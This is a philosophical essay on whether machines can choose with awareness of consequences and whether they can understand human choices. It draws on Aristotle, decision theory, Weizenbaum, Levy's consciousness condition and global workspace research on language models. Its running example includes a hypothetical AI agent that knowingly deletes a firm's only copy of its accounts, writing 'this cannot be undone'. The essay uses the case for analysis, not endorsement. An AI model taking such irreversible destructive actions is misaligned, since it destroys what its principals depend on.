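# Awareness of consequences in choice: whether machines can choose, and whether they can understand human choices

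## What choice, consequence, awareness and understanding mean

Awareness of consequences is an agent's knowledge, at the time it acts, of what its action will bring about. People usually have some of this knowledge. A patient who agrees to an operation has heard about the risks, and a driver who overtakes watches the oncoming lane. Many philosophers hold that a person without such awareness does not really choose, and courts and doctors apply versions of this idea. Computer programs now also pick one option over others, often without human supervision. This raises the questions of whether a machine can choose without the awareness people have when they choose, and whether it can understand people's choices or only predict them.

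Choice, in the plainest sense, is an agent's selection of one option over others it could have taken. Some definitions require more, such as that the agent act for reasons. But even the plain sense presupposes an agent, and Wong (2025) points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that people seldom argue for this assumption when they discuss machines. The standard AI textbook, by Russell and Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents and does not defend the premise. Philosophers of action mostly ask which movements a person makes and which merely happen to her. For example, she makes the movement when she raises a hand to greet a friend, but not when a magnetic pulse stimulates her brain and the hand goes up. Philosophers can start with this question because nobody doubts that a healthy adult can act, whereas with a machine the first question is whether it can act at all.

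### One folder, four agents

Suppose a firm's server is running out of disk space, and one large folder on it holds the only copy of the firm's accounts. Four different agents, on separate occasions, have the task of freeing some space, and each deletes that folder.

A clerk knows what is in the folder and deletes it anyway. A sleepwalker, who heard the instruction in the afternoon, sits down at her desk at night and repeats motions she has made a hundred times. A timed script, a short program that runs every night at two, deletes the largest folder that nobody has opened for ninety days. An AI agent, a text-producing AI model connected to tools, lists the folder's contents, writes "this cannot be undone", and issues the delete command.

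The sleepwalker example is less far-fetched than it sounds. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, describe how Kenneth Parks got up after falling asleep in May 1987, dressed and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house. There he assaulted his father-in-law and repeatedly stabbed his mother-in-law. He then drove to a police station, where he apparently first noticed the severe wounds to his hands. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

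### Five things that can come apart

All four agents cause the loss of the accounts. Causing an outcome doesn't require a mind, since a burst pipe above the server would have caused the same loss.

A more demanding condition is that, before acting, the agent has an outcome representation, meaning an internal state that stands for what would happen if it took a given action. The clerk has one, but the script holds only a size and a date, and nothing in it stands for a firm without accounts. The sleepwalker must represent something, since her hand finds the keys, but probably only the desk and the movements. The AI agent's sentence is weak evidence of an outcome representation on its own, because such warnings appear so often near talk of deletion that a system could produce one from that regularity alone.

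A representation of a consequence may also have no effect on the choice. The clerk may know what the folder holds and still delete it out of habit, because he clears the largest folder every Friday. Whether foresight guided him depends on what he would have done had he expected something else. If he wants the accounts gone, he will look for the backup when he hears of one, but if he is acting from habit, he will delete the folder whatever anyone tells him about it. We can test the AI agent the same way, by replacing its sentence with "the firm will close without these files" and checking whether it still issues the delete command.

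Guidance in turn is a weaker condition than access consciousness, which Block (1995) named in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. A content is access-conscious when it is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not treat the control of speech as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. Blindsight shows the difference between guidance and access. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess reliably whether a line there is vertical or horizontal when an experimenter presses them to. The information influences the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it until he has heard his own answer and believed it. The clerk, by contrast, can reason directly from what he knows. If a colleague mentions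 next month's tax return, he can work out at once that nobody will have the figures for it.

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and perhaps what it is like for the clerk to watch the folder disappear. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. He holds that it is distinct from any function, and illustrates this with an imagined "superblindsighter", a patient who has learned to prompt himself so that knowledge of the line pops into his thoughts. The patient can reason from this knowledge and report it, but insists that he does not see the line. Block does not know whether any such person exists and claims only that one is conceivable.

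| | Clerk | Sleepwalker | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the loss | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Represents it beforehand | yes | probably not | no | open |
| Acts under the guidance of that representation | yes, unless from habit | no | no | open |
| Has it available for reasoning and report | yes | no | no | it writes a report; the rest is open |
| Feels something about it | normally | probably not | no | disputed |

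The comparison of clerk and sleepwalker doesn't show that feeling makes weighing possible, even though he is conscious, she is not, and only he could have weighed the loss. Block found several writers making a similar inference from blindsight. But a blindsight patient lacks access to the stimulus as well as any experience of it, and the missing access explains his failure equally well. (The missing experience may cause the missing access, but that further hypothesis needs its own evidence.) A sleepwalker also lacks more than consciousness. King and Carruthers report that the pathways that drive movement are active in a sleepwalker while most of the cortex, including the areas for decision-making, is not. They think Parks's acquittal made sense because sleep had shut down his values and his capacity to decide, and not simply because he was unconscious.

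They also doubt that feeling matters much to excuses. Someone who says "I didn't see you there" is pleading ignorance of what they were doing, and hardly anyone excuses an act by saying that it came without a feeling.

### The global workspace

We don't notice most of the brain's work, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping balance. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how a small part of that work becomes conscious. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that run in parallel and largely independently. They compete to get information into a shared workspace with limited capacity. Whatever gets in is sent to processors across the brain, so the systems for speech, memory, planning and movement can all use it. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) illustrates the competition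 with an experiment in which each eye sees a different picture. The viewer experiences only one picture at a time, switching between the two. In the disk-space example, once the clerk's thought that this is the only copy enters the workspace, it reaches the systems that plan his next movement and form his next sentence.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, describe what entry into the workspace looks like in brain recordings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads through the prefrontal cortex and many connected areas. They call this ignition. A stimulus too weak to notice sets off a small local wave that quickly dies away.

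Researchers disagree about how much the theory explains. King and Carruthers use it as an account of access consciousness. So does Neil Levy, the philosopher they criticise, who argues from it that responsibility requires consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read it as a theory of felt experience too. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is "nothing more, nothing less" than its entering the workspace, and they expect the puzzle about felt experience to disappear once the mechanism is clear. In 1995, Block had objected to a different theory of the brain basis of consciousness that nobody could say why the proposed brain process should come with experience at all. If Dehaene and Naccache are right, a machine that has a workspace and can monitor its own states has everything consciousness requires. If Block is right, an AI agent could pass every test of access and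 we still wouldn't know whether it feels anything.

### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and successive layers of computation read from the list and add to it. The network then uses the final state of the list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers train the model further so that it answers like an assistant.

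An AI agent is such a model inside a program that gives it tools. When the model produces a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents from 2023 that also stored their observations, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. Before each decision, the program fetched the entries that scored highest for recency, importance and relevance. In the disk-space case, the model reads the instruction and the folder listing and produces "this cannot be undone". With that sentence in its input, it then produces the delete command. The model is somewhat like the blindsight patient who has heard his own guess. Once the words are out, it can use them as a premise, whether or not it had that information available before. We can therefore look for a representation of the loss in both the written sentence and the computation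 that produces each token, and the two may not agree.

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers cited a common observation that standard language models do not seem to have a global workspace, though he thought developers could add one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed to add it by rearranging the program around the model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like a workspace had formed inside Claude during training, without anyone designing it. They searched for internal patterns that, on average over a thousand varied passages, make a given word more likely, now or later in the text. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. Anthropic reports that when the team kept Claude from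 using the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

One of their experiments bears directly on guidance. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then gave French as the language of the passage and the franc as the country's old currency. When it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The representation affected the model's answers but not its routine writing, so finding a representation of the lost accounts inside an AI agent would not by itself show that the representation influenced the delete command.

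Gurnee and colleagues take no position on felt experience. They also concede that information passes through their model's layers in one direction, whereas loops of activity sustain the workspace in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who discussed the work with the team while it was under way, see clear signs of access and first signs of self-monitoring, but they stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. A hostile essay, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, complains that the paper has not been peer reviewed and that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. The second complaint counts against any inference to feeling, but much less against the language swap, which concerns what the model does.

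### Predicting a decision and understanding it

A colleague who has noticed that the clerk clears the largest folder every Friday can predict the deletion without knowing why he does it. Understanding the decision means grasping why it made sense to the clerk, including what he thought the folder was, what he wanted, and what would have changed his mind. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose account of intentional action Wong summarises, held that a person acts intentionally only if she can say why she is doing what she does. Understanding someone else's decision is, roughly, being able to give that answer on their behalf.

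Wong also retells a thought experiment of Daniel Dennett's in which a Martian scientist can calculate everything from physics. If the Martian watched the clerk, it would predict his keystroke to the millisecond without any notion of a firm or an account. Dennett thinks it would still miss real patterns that an observer sees by ascribing beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the intentional stance. These patterns let people predict actions with little calculation. For example, anyone who knows that Krisztina likes Handel can expect her to buy a ticket when the opera puts on *Orlando*.

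Unlike the Martian, language models learn from text in which people constantly explain one another by what they believe and want. They might still have learned only which words tend to accompany which decisions. To find out, one would have to ask a model not only to predict the clerk's decision but also to say why he made it, what would have stopped him, and what he would do in an office unlike any in the training text. Philosophers would still disagree about whether a model that passed such tests understood the clerk's choice. For Dennett, a system counts as having beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes sense of its behaviour, so such a model could hardly lack understanding. John Searle denied that a program has any understanding of its own, however good its answers.

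### What each kind of evidence can show

Behaviour is an unreliable guide to agency. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people readily see agents in geometric shapes moving on a screen. Judging by inner structure can lead to the opposite error, because anyone who uses the human brain as the standard may arbitrarily exclude machines that are built differently. Wong concludes that the inquiry needs to consider both behaviour and inner structure.

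Only argument can settle what choosing requires. Experiments show what people and machines do and, where the researchers intervene as in the language swap, what makes them do it. Some read experiments in the style of Benjamin Libet and Daniel Wegner as showing that consciousness plays no significant role in producing action. King and Carruthers observe that these experiments bear on responsibility only for someone who already assumes that responsibility requires consciousness. Mathematical proofs are certain, but only about agents that satisfy their assumptions. The practice of courts and clinics shows which standard people settle on when they have to decide a case. Records of AI agents at work show what a system did, but seldom why. Surveys show what people believe. Shepherd reported in 2015 that ordinary judgments of responsibility seem to shift with judgments about felt experience. King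 and Carruthers reply that even if most people thought consciousness necessary for responsibility, that would not make it so.

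## Why choosing is thought to require knowing what will follow

### Aristotle on ignorance and choice

The classic source for this requirement is the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle works out when we should pardon someone for a bad act. He accepts two excuses. One is compulsion, where the cause lies outside the person, as when a wind carries him off, and the other is ignorance.

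Ignorance of the particulars of an act can excuse a man, but ignorance of right and wrong does not, since people blame him for it. The particulars are who is acting, what he is doing, what or whom he is acting on, with what instrument, to what end, and how. One man sets off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it works. Another thinks a pointed spear has a button on its tip. A third gives someone a draught to save him, and it kills him. The man with the spear is wrong about a present fact, but the mistake excuses him because he thinks the spear is blunt and so doesn't expect a wound. The man with the draught is wrong about the result. F. H. Peters, whose translation Standard Ebooks publishes, notes that the Greek for "end" usually means the intended result, but that an agent can be ignorant only of the actual one.

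For Aristotle, choice requires more than acting voluntarily. Children and animals act voluntarily, and so do adults on the spur of the moment, but none of them is choosing. A person who chooses has first deliberated. He takes some end for granted, such as health, and works backwards through the possible means until he reaches something he can do now. Aristotle therefore defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". At every step the person has to ask what each means would bring about, but he does not need to be certain of the answer. People do not deliberate about the solstices, which always happen in the same way, but they do deliberate about medical treatment and navigation, where things usually go a certain way but the outcome is obscure.

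On this view, the clerk who clears the largest folder every Friday, knowing that it contains the accounts, deletes them voluntarily. But if he does it from habit, without deliberating, he has not chosen to delete them.

### Acts under descriptions

Twentieth-century philosophers of action arrived at a similar requirement by asking what makes a movement intentional. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the cistern of a house after someone has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the cistern and poisoning the people in the house, and all of these are true descriptions of one action. For each description, Anscombe asks the man why he is doing it. If he answers "I didn't know I was doing that", the action is not intentional under that description.

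In an example Donald Davidson gave in 1963, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action, intentional under the first three descriptions but not the fourth. A person's ignorance of a consequence therefore limits what we can say they meant to do, but they still acted.

Many descriptions of actions already include a consequence. "Poisoning the household" describes both the pumping of poisoned water and its result, so knowing what one is doing and knowing what will follow overlap a lot. Davidson makes the link tighter by holding that a person acts for a reason when her desire for something and her belief that the action will promote it cause her to act. If choosing means taking one option over another for a reason, then anyone who chooses has a belief about what the option will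 do. This is the most direct argument for the requirement, which philosophers call the epistemic condition. A critic could deny that every choice is made for a reason, since people seem to pick between equally good options without one. A critic could also deny that every reason concerns a result, since people seem to do some things on principle.

### Savage's omelette

Decision theory gives the same idea a mathematical form. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage started from states of the world, which the agent does not control and may not know; consequences, which are what the agent cares about; and acts. *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) defines an act as a function from states to consequences. To specify an act, one lists what it would lead to in each state.

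Savage's own example, which Richard Jeffrey retells in *Savage's Omelet* (1976), is about making an omelette. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the job. A sixth egg, which is either good or rotten, lies beside the bowl, and you must use it or waste it. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away.

Suppose the egg has a 0.8 chance of being good. The table gives each consequence a utility, a number for how much the cook wants it. Four of these numbers come from Briggs's *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, which uses a second bowl instead of the saucer. The two for throwing the egg away are illustrative.

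| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (5) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (−2) | 3.6 |
| Break it into the saucer | six-egg omelette, extra washing-up (4) | five-egg omelette, extra washing-up (3) | 3.8 |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted (3) | five-egg omelette (4) | 3.2 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. For the bowl this is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6. The saucer is the best choice here, as it is whenever the probability that the egg is good lies between one-half and five-sixths. Above that range the cook should break the egg straight into the bowl, and below it he should throw the egg away.

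The cook doesn't know whether the egg is rotten, so he doesn't know what will happen. But to fill in the table, he must know what would happen if it were. The framework thus requires conditional knowledge instead of knowledge of the actual consequence. The agent must know what each option would lead to in each case he takes seriously, and roughly how likely each case is.

### Fitting the theory without understanding anything

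Savage began with preferences between acts rather than with the numbers in the table, and he laid down axioms for those preferences. One axiom is that anyone who prefers a first act to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. He then proved that if a person's preferences obey all the axioms, there is a set of probabilities and a set of utilities for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the two halves of this result to earlier work. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had derived personal probabilities from coherent betting for money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given and shown that a person whose preferences fit certain axioms behaves as if he were maximising a utility function.

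The words "as if" matter because the proof derives the numbers from the pattern of preferences without assuming anything about what produced that pattern. Someone who has worked through the omelette table might pin up a card in the kitchen that reads "Use the saucer for the sixth egg." A new cook could follow the card without knowing that eggs can go bad. His behaviour would fit the theory exactly, and an observer could assign him a probability of 0.8 and a distaste for ruined omelettes, although he has neither in mind.

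Decision theory implies the epistemic condition only if it is read as a description of what goes on inside the agent. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) read it this way in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. Their agent builds a model of its surroundings, copies the model for each possible action, works out in each copy what the action would lead to, and performs the action with the best expected result. They admit that people seldom calculate like this and call the formula an unrealistic idealisation, but they think it captures the rough form of many decisions.

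They also consider a look-up table that, like the card on the wall, stores the right action for every situation. They reply that in a complex environment the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals, which is more than any realistic agent could hold. This reply is sound for agents that cope with a wide range of new situations, but it does not apply to the cook, who faces one situation and needs one entry. Whether an agent that behaves well has foreseen anything therefore depends partly on how varied its tasks are, and a good record on a narrow task is poor evidence of foresight.

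### Weizenbaum: deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that even a machine that could foresee consequences would lack something. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning people's sentences into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage that David Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that instrumental reason can make decisions, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short description of the book, states that deciding is something a programmer can ultimately program, whereas choice is the product of judgment.

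Weizenbaum offered several arguments. In the book he imagines questioning a program that moves toy blocks about. Asked why it did something, the program cites an earlier step, then the step before that, and finally the user's command. A person's answers can end instead with "because I chose to". A second argument, which Berry takes up in *Judging Computation* (2024), is that a computer's verdict would be a calculation with only one possible outcome, so "judgment" is the wrong word for it. The third argument, about upbringing, appears in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). He says that he sees no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but that it would learn from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence would remain alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs.

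Each argument has a gap. The answer "Because I chose to" ends the questions without explaining anything, and a programmer can make a machine print it. Anscombe's questioning usually ends with a more informative answer, which names something the person wanted and saw as good. The argument from a single outcome would also rule out human judgment if human decisions have sufficient causes. Using a random number gives a program many possible outcomes but doesn't make it any better at judging.

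The third argument is the strongest. John McCarthy, who ran the rival artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, replied to it within days. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) pointed to people who are deaf, mute and blind but still develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. His example shows that a mind can reach human understanding with very little of the usual input. It is weaker evidence about machines, because these people still have human bodies and grow up among people who care for them.

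Three years later the philosopher James Moor answered Weizenbaum at more length in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). Moor separates a narrow sense of making a decision, as when you pick any card from a magician's pack, from a broad sense that includes examining and evaluating the options. He thinks Arthur Samuel's checkers program already made decisions in the broad sense, because it looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position with a weighted formula, and adjusted the weights with experience. To the objection that computers are alien, Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses lack of information with lack of competence. An informed outsider can decide well, and a computer that never has a bacterial infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. In the passages Moor quotes from the book, Weizenbaum also makes a more sweeping claim than in his letter to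 McCarthy, that the machine's intelligence is alien to "any and all authentic human concerns". He needed that stronger claim to rule out machine judges and psychiatrists in principle, but he argued only for the weaker one.

The checkers program also shows how much Weizenbaum differs from Aristotle. The program is given the goal of winning and searches for the means, which is very nearly what Aristotle calls deliberation, except that Aristotle's agent also desires the end. Weizenbaum would call it mere deciding. He thinks choice requires a say over the ends, which foresight can't provide, however good it is. Moor also treats decisions about ends as separate, but for a different reason. He would forbid computers to decide our basic goals and values because we want them to work for our ends, and he doesn't claim that they would be unable to decide them.

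### The carbon-copy writer

Davidson himself gave the best-known counterexample to a strict version of the epistemic condition. In 1978 he described a man who presses hard as he writes to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet, and isn't confident that it is. But if all ten copies are legible, he has made them intentionally.

The case of the man making ten copies counts against any rule that the agent must believe the result will follow. It is also awkward for Anscombe, who held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to look. Her defenders can say that the man at least knows he is pressing hard in order to make copies. That is true, but it concedes the point, because he then knows his aim rather than the result. Savage's framework handles the case easily. Ten copies are one possible consequence of pressing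 hard, with a probability of perhaps a third, and pressing lightly would bring that probability close to zero. The man needs a belief about how pressing affects his chances, but he doesn't need to expect success.

### Forgetting and carelessness

People also blame one another for outcomes the other person never considered. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She gets caught up in a dispute inside and forgets the dog for hours. When she comes back, it is unconscious. She loves the dog and never decided to take a risk with it, yet most people think she is at fault.

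Aristotle distinguishes acting *by reason of* ignorance from acting *in* ignorance, as a man does when drink causes his ignorance. He notes that lawmakers double the penalty for drunken offenders because the offenders could have avoided getting drunk. Lawmakers also punish people who, through carelessness, don't know what they should. To the objection that a man may simply be the careless kind, Aristotle answers that the man became careless through the way he lived. He compares him to someone who has thrown a stone and cannot call it back, but who had the power not to throw it.

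Tracing blame back like this often turns up no earlier act to blame. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that we can blame someone for an act done in ignorance only if she is to blame for the ignorance, and that this blame must ultimately trace back to something she did while believing it was wrong. The mother in Sher's story probably did no such thing. Zimmerman accepts that, as a result, far fewer people are blameworthy than we suppose. Sher rejects this conclusion and holds that the mother can be responsible without any such earlier act, provided that her lapse falls below a reasonable standard and comes from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is.

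Whichever of them is right, the case does not show that anyone can *choose* without foresight. Nobody would say that the mother chose to leave the dog in the heat, so if she is to blame, it is for something she didn't choose. Similarly, a firm that runs a script on its server without checking what the script deletes may be at fault for the loss of the accounts, but it did not choose to lose them.

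### Accidents and principles

Every act has endless consequences, and no one can foresee them all. If choosing required knowing all of them, no one would ever have chosen anything. But a person can choose an act under one description without choosing it under another. The householder did not choose to alert the prowler, because he didn't know he would, but he still chose to turn on the light.

Even a person who would refuse to betray a friend whatever happens needs to know something about the consequences of her acts. She can't refuse unless she recognises that giving his address to the men at the door would betray him, though she doesn't weigh that outcome against others. Aristotle allows for refusals of this kind. He says that we ought to refuse some acts even at the cost of death after fearful suffering, and he finds it absurd that anything could have "forced" Alcmaeon, in Euripides' play,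 to kill his mother. One could fit such a refusal into Savage's scheme by adding "having betrayed a friend" to the list of consequences and giving it an enormous negative utility, but any behaviour can be fitted in the same way, so doing this doesn't explain her choice.

### Ties

Sometimes the consequences do not settle a choice, even when the agent foresees them perfectly well. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, base an argument against machine agency on such cases. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone choosing between careers as a trapeze artist and a philosopher. After she has weighed every consideration, the reasons come out equal. According to Chang, she can flip a coin, which seems wrong for so important a decision, go through the reasons again, or make some consideration, such as a secret love of sequins, into *her* reason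 by an act of will. Chang holds that this last option is rational and that people partly create who they are by taking it.

Swanepoel and Corks argue that machines have nothing like the third way. Their evidence is a survey of how image-classifying neural networks break ties. If several networks vote on whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat and the vote is tied, the system may go by which animal was more common in its training pictures, compare how confident the networks were, or look for the most similar known picture. If these methods fail, it uses the answer of the network with the lowest index number or of one picked at random. By contrast, a manager torn between two equally good applicants may decide that one applicant's membership of a debating club is her reason for hiring him. Swanepoel and Corks say that she exercises her agency to the fullest in doing so.

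The argument has three weaknesses. First, training frequency, confidence and similarity don't really break a tie between equal reasons, since each adds evidence about what is in the picture. Second, classifiers are a poor test case because they label things and do not act. An AI agent built on a language model can write out a consideration, call it decisive and act on it. It might be willing a reason or only producing the words for it, and we can't determine which from a survey of voting rules. Third, the same doubt applies to the manager, since an observer cannot distinguish her from someone who picked at random and found a justification afterwards. Even the philosophers whom Swanepoel and Corks cite disagree about what people do here. Marc Champagne concludes that either the options are never exactly equal or agents fall back on something other than reasoning, such as the will. Stone lists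 picking, randomising, deferring and judging, and calls all of them non-reasoned.

Ties show that complete foresight can leave a choice unsettled, but not that people can choose without foresight. The would-be trapeze artist is in a tie only because she has compared the two lives, and she would drop one of them at once if she learned something bad enough about it. Even the person who takes a card from the conjuror's pack knows the relevant fact, that it doesn't matter to him which card he takes.

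### How much, and in what detail

A modest condition remains after these cases. An agent chooses between options only if it has some idea of what each might lead to, in the respects that matter to it, and would have selected differently if its expectations had been different enough. The agent may be unsure of success, as the writer is, and may miss many side effects. This leaves open whether the idea must be conscious. The cook who obeys the card and the clerk who deletes from habit do not meet the condition, although both choose in the ordinary sense of the word.

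In the omelette example, a small detail can change the answer. If the cook doesn't mind wasting an egg, "five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted" is worth 4 to him instead of 3. Throwing the egg away then has an expected utility of 4.0 and beats the saucer. Looking further ahead can also change the answer. In Briggs's version, a nearby pizzeria is open with probability 0.75, and a pizza is worth 2. A cook who thinks of ordering one if the omelette fails should break the egg straight into the bowl, because that plan has an expected utility of 4.2. Savage knew that looking ahead has no natural end. He wrote that the principle of looking before you leap, taken to the limit, would have a person plan her whole life at once, and that even planning a picnic this way is beyond human power. People therefore decide within small worlds, with a few states and a few consequences.

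When we ask what someone chose, she sets the boundary of the small world, because a consequence she never considered cannot have been part of her choice. When we ask whether to blame her, we extend the boundary to include what she should have considered. The clerk chose to destroy the firm's accounts if he knew that the folder held them and that there was no copy. If next month's tax return never occurred to him, he did not choose to cause trouble with it, though the firm may well blame him for that trouble.

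## Whether that knowledge has to be conscious

An agent might have accurate expectations about its options, and act on them, without being conscious of doing so. Some philosophers think this is not enough and add a consciousness condition, which requires the knowledge to be conscious when the agent acts.

Most of them write about moral responsibility, and only some of what they say applies to choice. If a person can be responsible for an act because she chose it, even though she was not conscious of what would follow, then choosing does not require consciousness. But blame may require consciousness for reasons that don't apply to choice, so an argument that machines cannot be responsible does not show that they cannot choose.

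### What an agent can check against its values

The fullest defence of the consciousness condition is Neil Levy's book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, sets out its argument. Levy holds that a person is responsible for an act only if she is conscious of some of the facts that make it good or bad. She need not be conscious of everything that moved her, since nobody ever is, and what counts is the facts as she takes them to be. (Levy thinks that, because of luck, nobody is ever responsible for anything. The book asks only what responsibility would require.)

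Levy uses "consciousness" to mean something very close to access consciousness. The person must be able to recall the information easily, given a wide range of ordinary cues, and it must be influencing what she does at the time. King and Carruthers discuss his example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date influences her choice, but she has walked past the wedding photographs all week without remembering, so she cannot recall it easily. Levy concludes that choosing the necklace does not make her responsible for forgetting.

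Levy's argument depends on the global workspace theory. He thinks that information outside the workspace can drive only what he calls action scripts, learned chains of movements in which each movement triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Scripts can be elaborate. One woman who had taken a sleeping pill got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks, and afterwards remembered none of it. But a script responds only to learned cues. The sleepwalker Kenneth Parks could follow the streets to his mother-in-law's house, but he didn't stop when she begged him to.

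By contrast, information in the workspace can interact with the full range of a person's beliefs, plans and values. Shepherd and Levy (2020) write in *Consciousness and Morality* that the workspace lets an agent assess actions "and their predicted consequences" against her values and projects. Levy thinks this matters on either of the two leading accounts of responsibility. If responsibility depends on control, a person must be able to respond to moral reasons, and she cannot respond to a fact that never reaches the systems that would weigh it. If it depends on whether the act expresses who she is, the act must first have been assessed against her values.

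Levy applies this to an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), who asked people to rate two candidates for police chief. One was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. The experimenters varied which candidate was the man. Participants preferred the man either way, and rated whichever qualification he had as more important. Levy thinks they checked this invented criterion against their values but did not check the sexism behind it. He does not hold them directly responsible for the sexism if they would have changed their minds on noticing it.

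### Weighing without awareness

King and Carruthers reply that the brain also evaluates information before it reaches the workspace. One network directs attention according to the person's current goals. A second monitors sights, sounds and memories that she is not attending to, compares them with her standing values and goals, and competes for her attention. This is why someone absorbed in a conversation at a party notices her name in the conversation behind her.

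If they are right, the date on the calendar may have activated her memory of the anniversary, and the second network may have ranked it below the evening with friends. Her husband would then have some reason to say that she didn't care enough. King and Carruthers don't claim to know that this happened, and they add that a terrible week at work would excuse her more than a preoccupation with her fantasy football team would. In most real cases nobody can tell which memories became active, so their account shows how forgetting could express a person's values but doesn't establish that it did in any given case.

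They agree with Levy that conscious reflection draws on more of a person's beliefs. An interviewer who hurriedly rejects a black candidate because he "doesn't feel right" may be acting on one narrow bias that his belief in equality would have opposed if he had stopped to think. They still blame him, but less than they blame an interviewer who thinks it over and decides that he wants no black employees. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of Levy's book suggests a related reply, that a person who cared enough about equality would have called the relevant attitudes to mind. An attitude that *could* enter the workspace may therefore already reflect something about who she is.

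Levy's opponents also cite Huckleberry Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim escape although he believes he ought to turn him in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise, even though he isn't aware that what he is doing is right. Whether or not she is right, the case does not show that people choose without awareness of consequences. Huck knows that Jim will get away if he keeps quiet, though he doesn't know that this is a good reason to keep quiet.

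Brain recordings are also weaker evidence against the consciousness condition than many people supposed. In Benjamin Libet's experiment, a build-up of electrical activity preceded people's reported urge to move by about 350 milliseconds. Soon and colleagues (2008) predicted which of two buttons a person would press, with around 60 per cent accuracy, about seven seconds before the person pressed it. Shepherd and Levy point out that if the decision had been irrevocable by then, nobody could drive a car, because drivers respond to things that happen well within seven seconds. The early activity is more likely an inclination than a decision. Levy also holds that a person needs to be conscious while weighing her reasons, which usually takes much longer than starting a movement.

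### Beings that foresee everything and feel nothing

Levy agrees with King and Carruthers on one point, that missing information excuses people but missing feeling does not. He illustrates this with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that work exactly as humans do but have no experiences. A zombie that treads on your foot has the same information a person would have, so it has the same excuse or lack of one.

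*Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva 2019) presents Levy as arguing that zombies can do everything we can do, and that we can do whatever it takes to be responsible, so zombies can be responsible too and feeling is not necessary. Madva objects that the first premise assumes what Levy needs to prove. He appeals to P. F. Strawson (1962), who explained responsibility through the emotions, such as resentment and gratitude, with which people respond to one another's good or ill will. A zombie may shout "I'll never forgive you!", but it feels no resentment. If resenting someone is among the things we do, then zombies can't do everything we can do, and the first premise is false.

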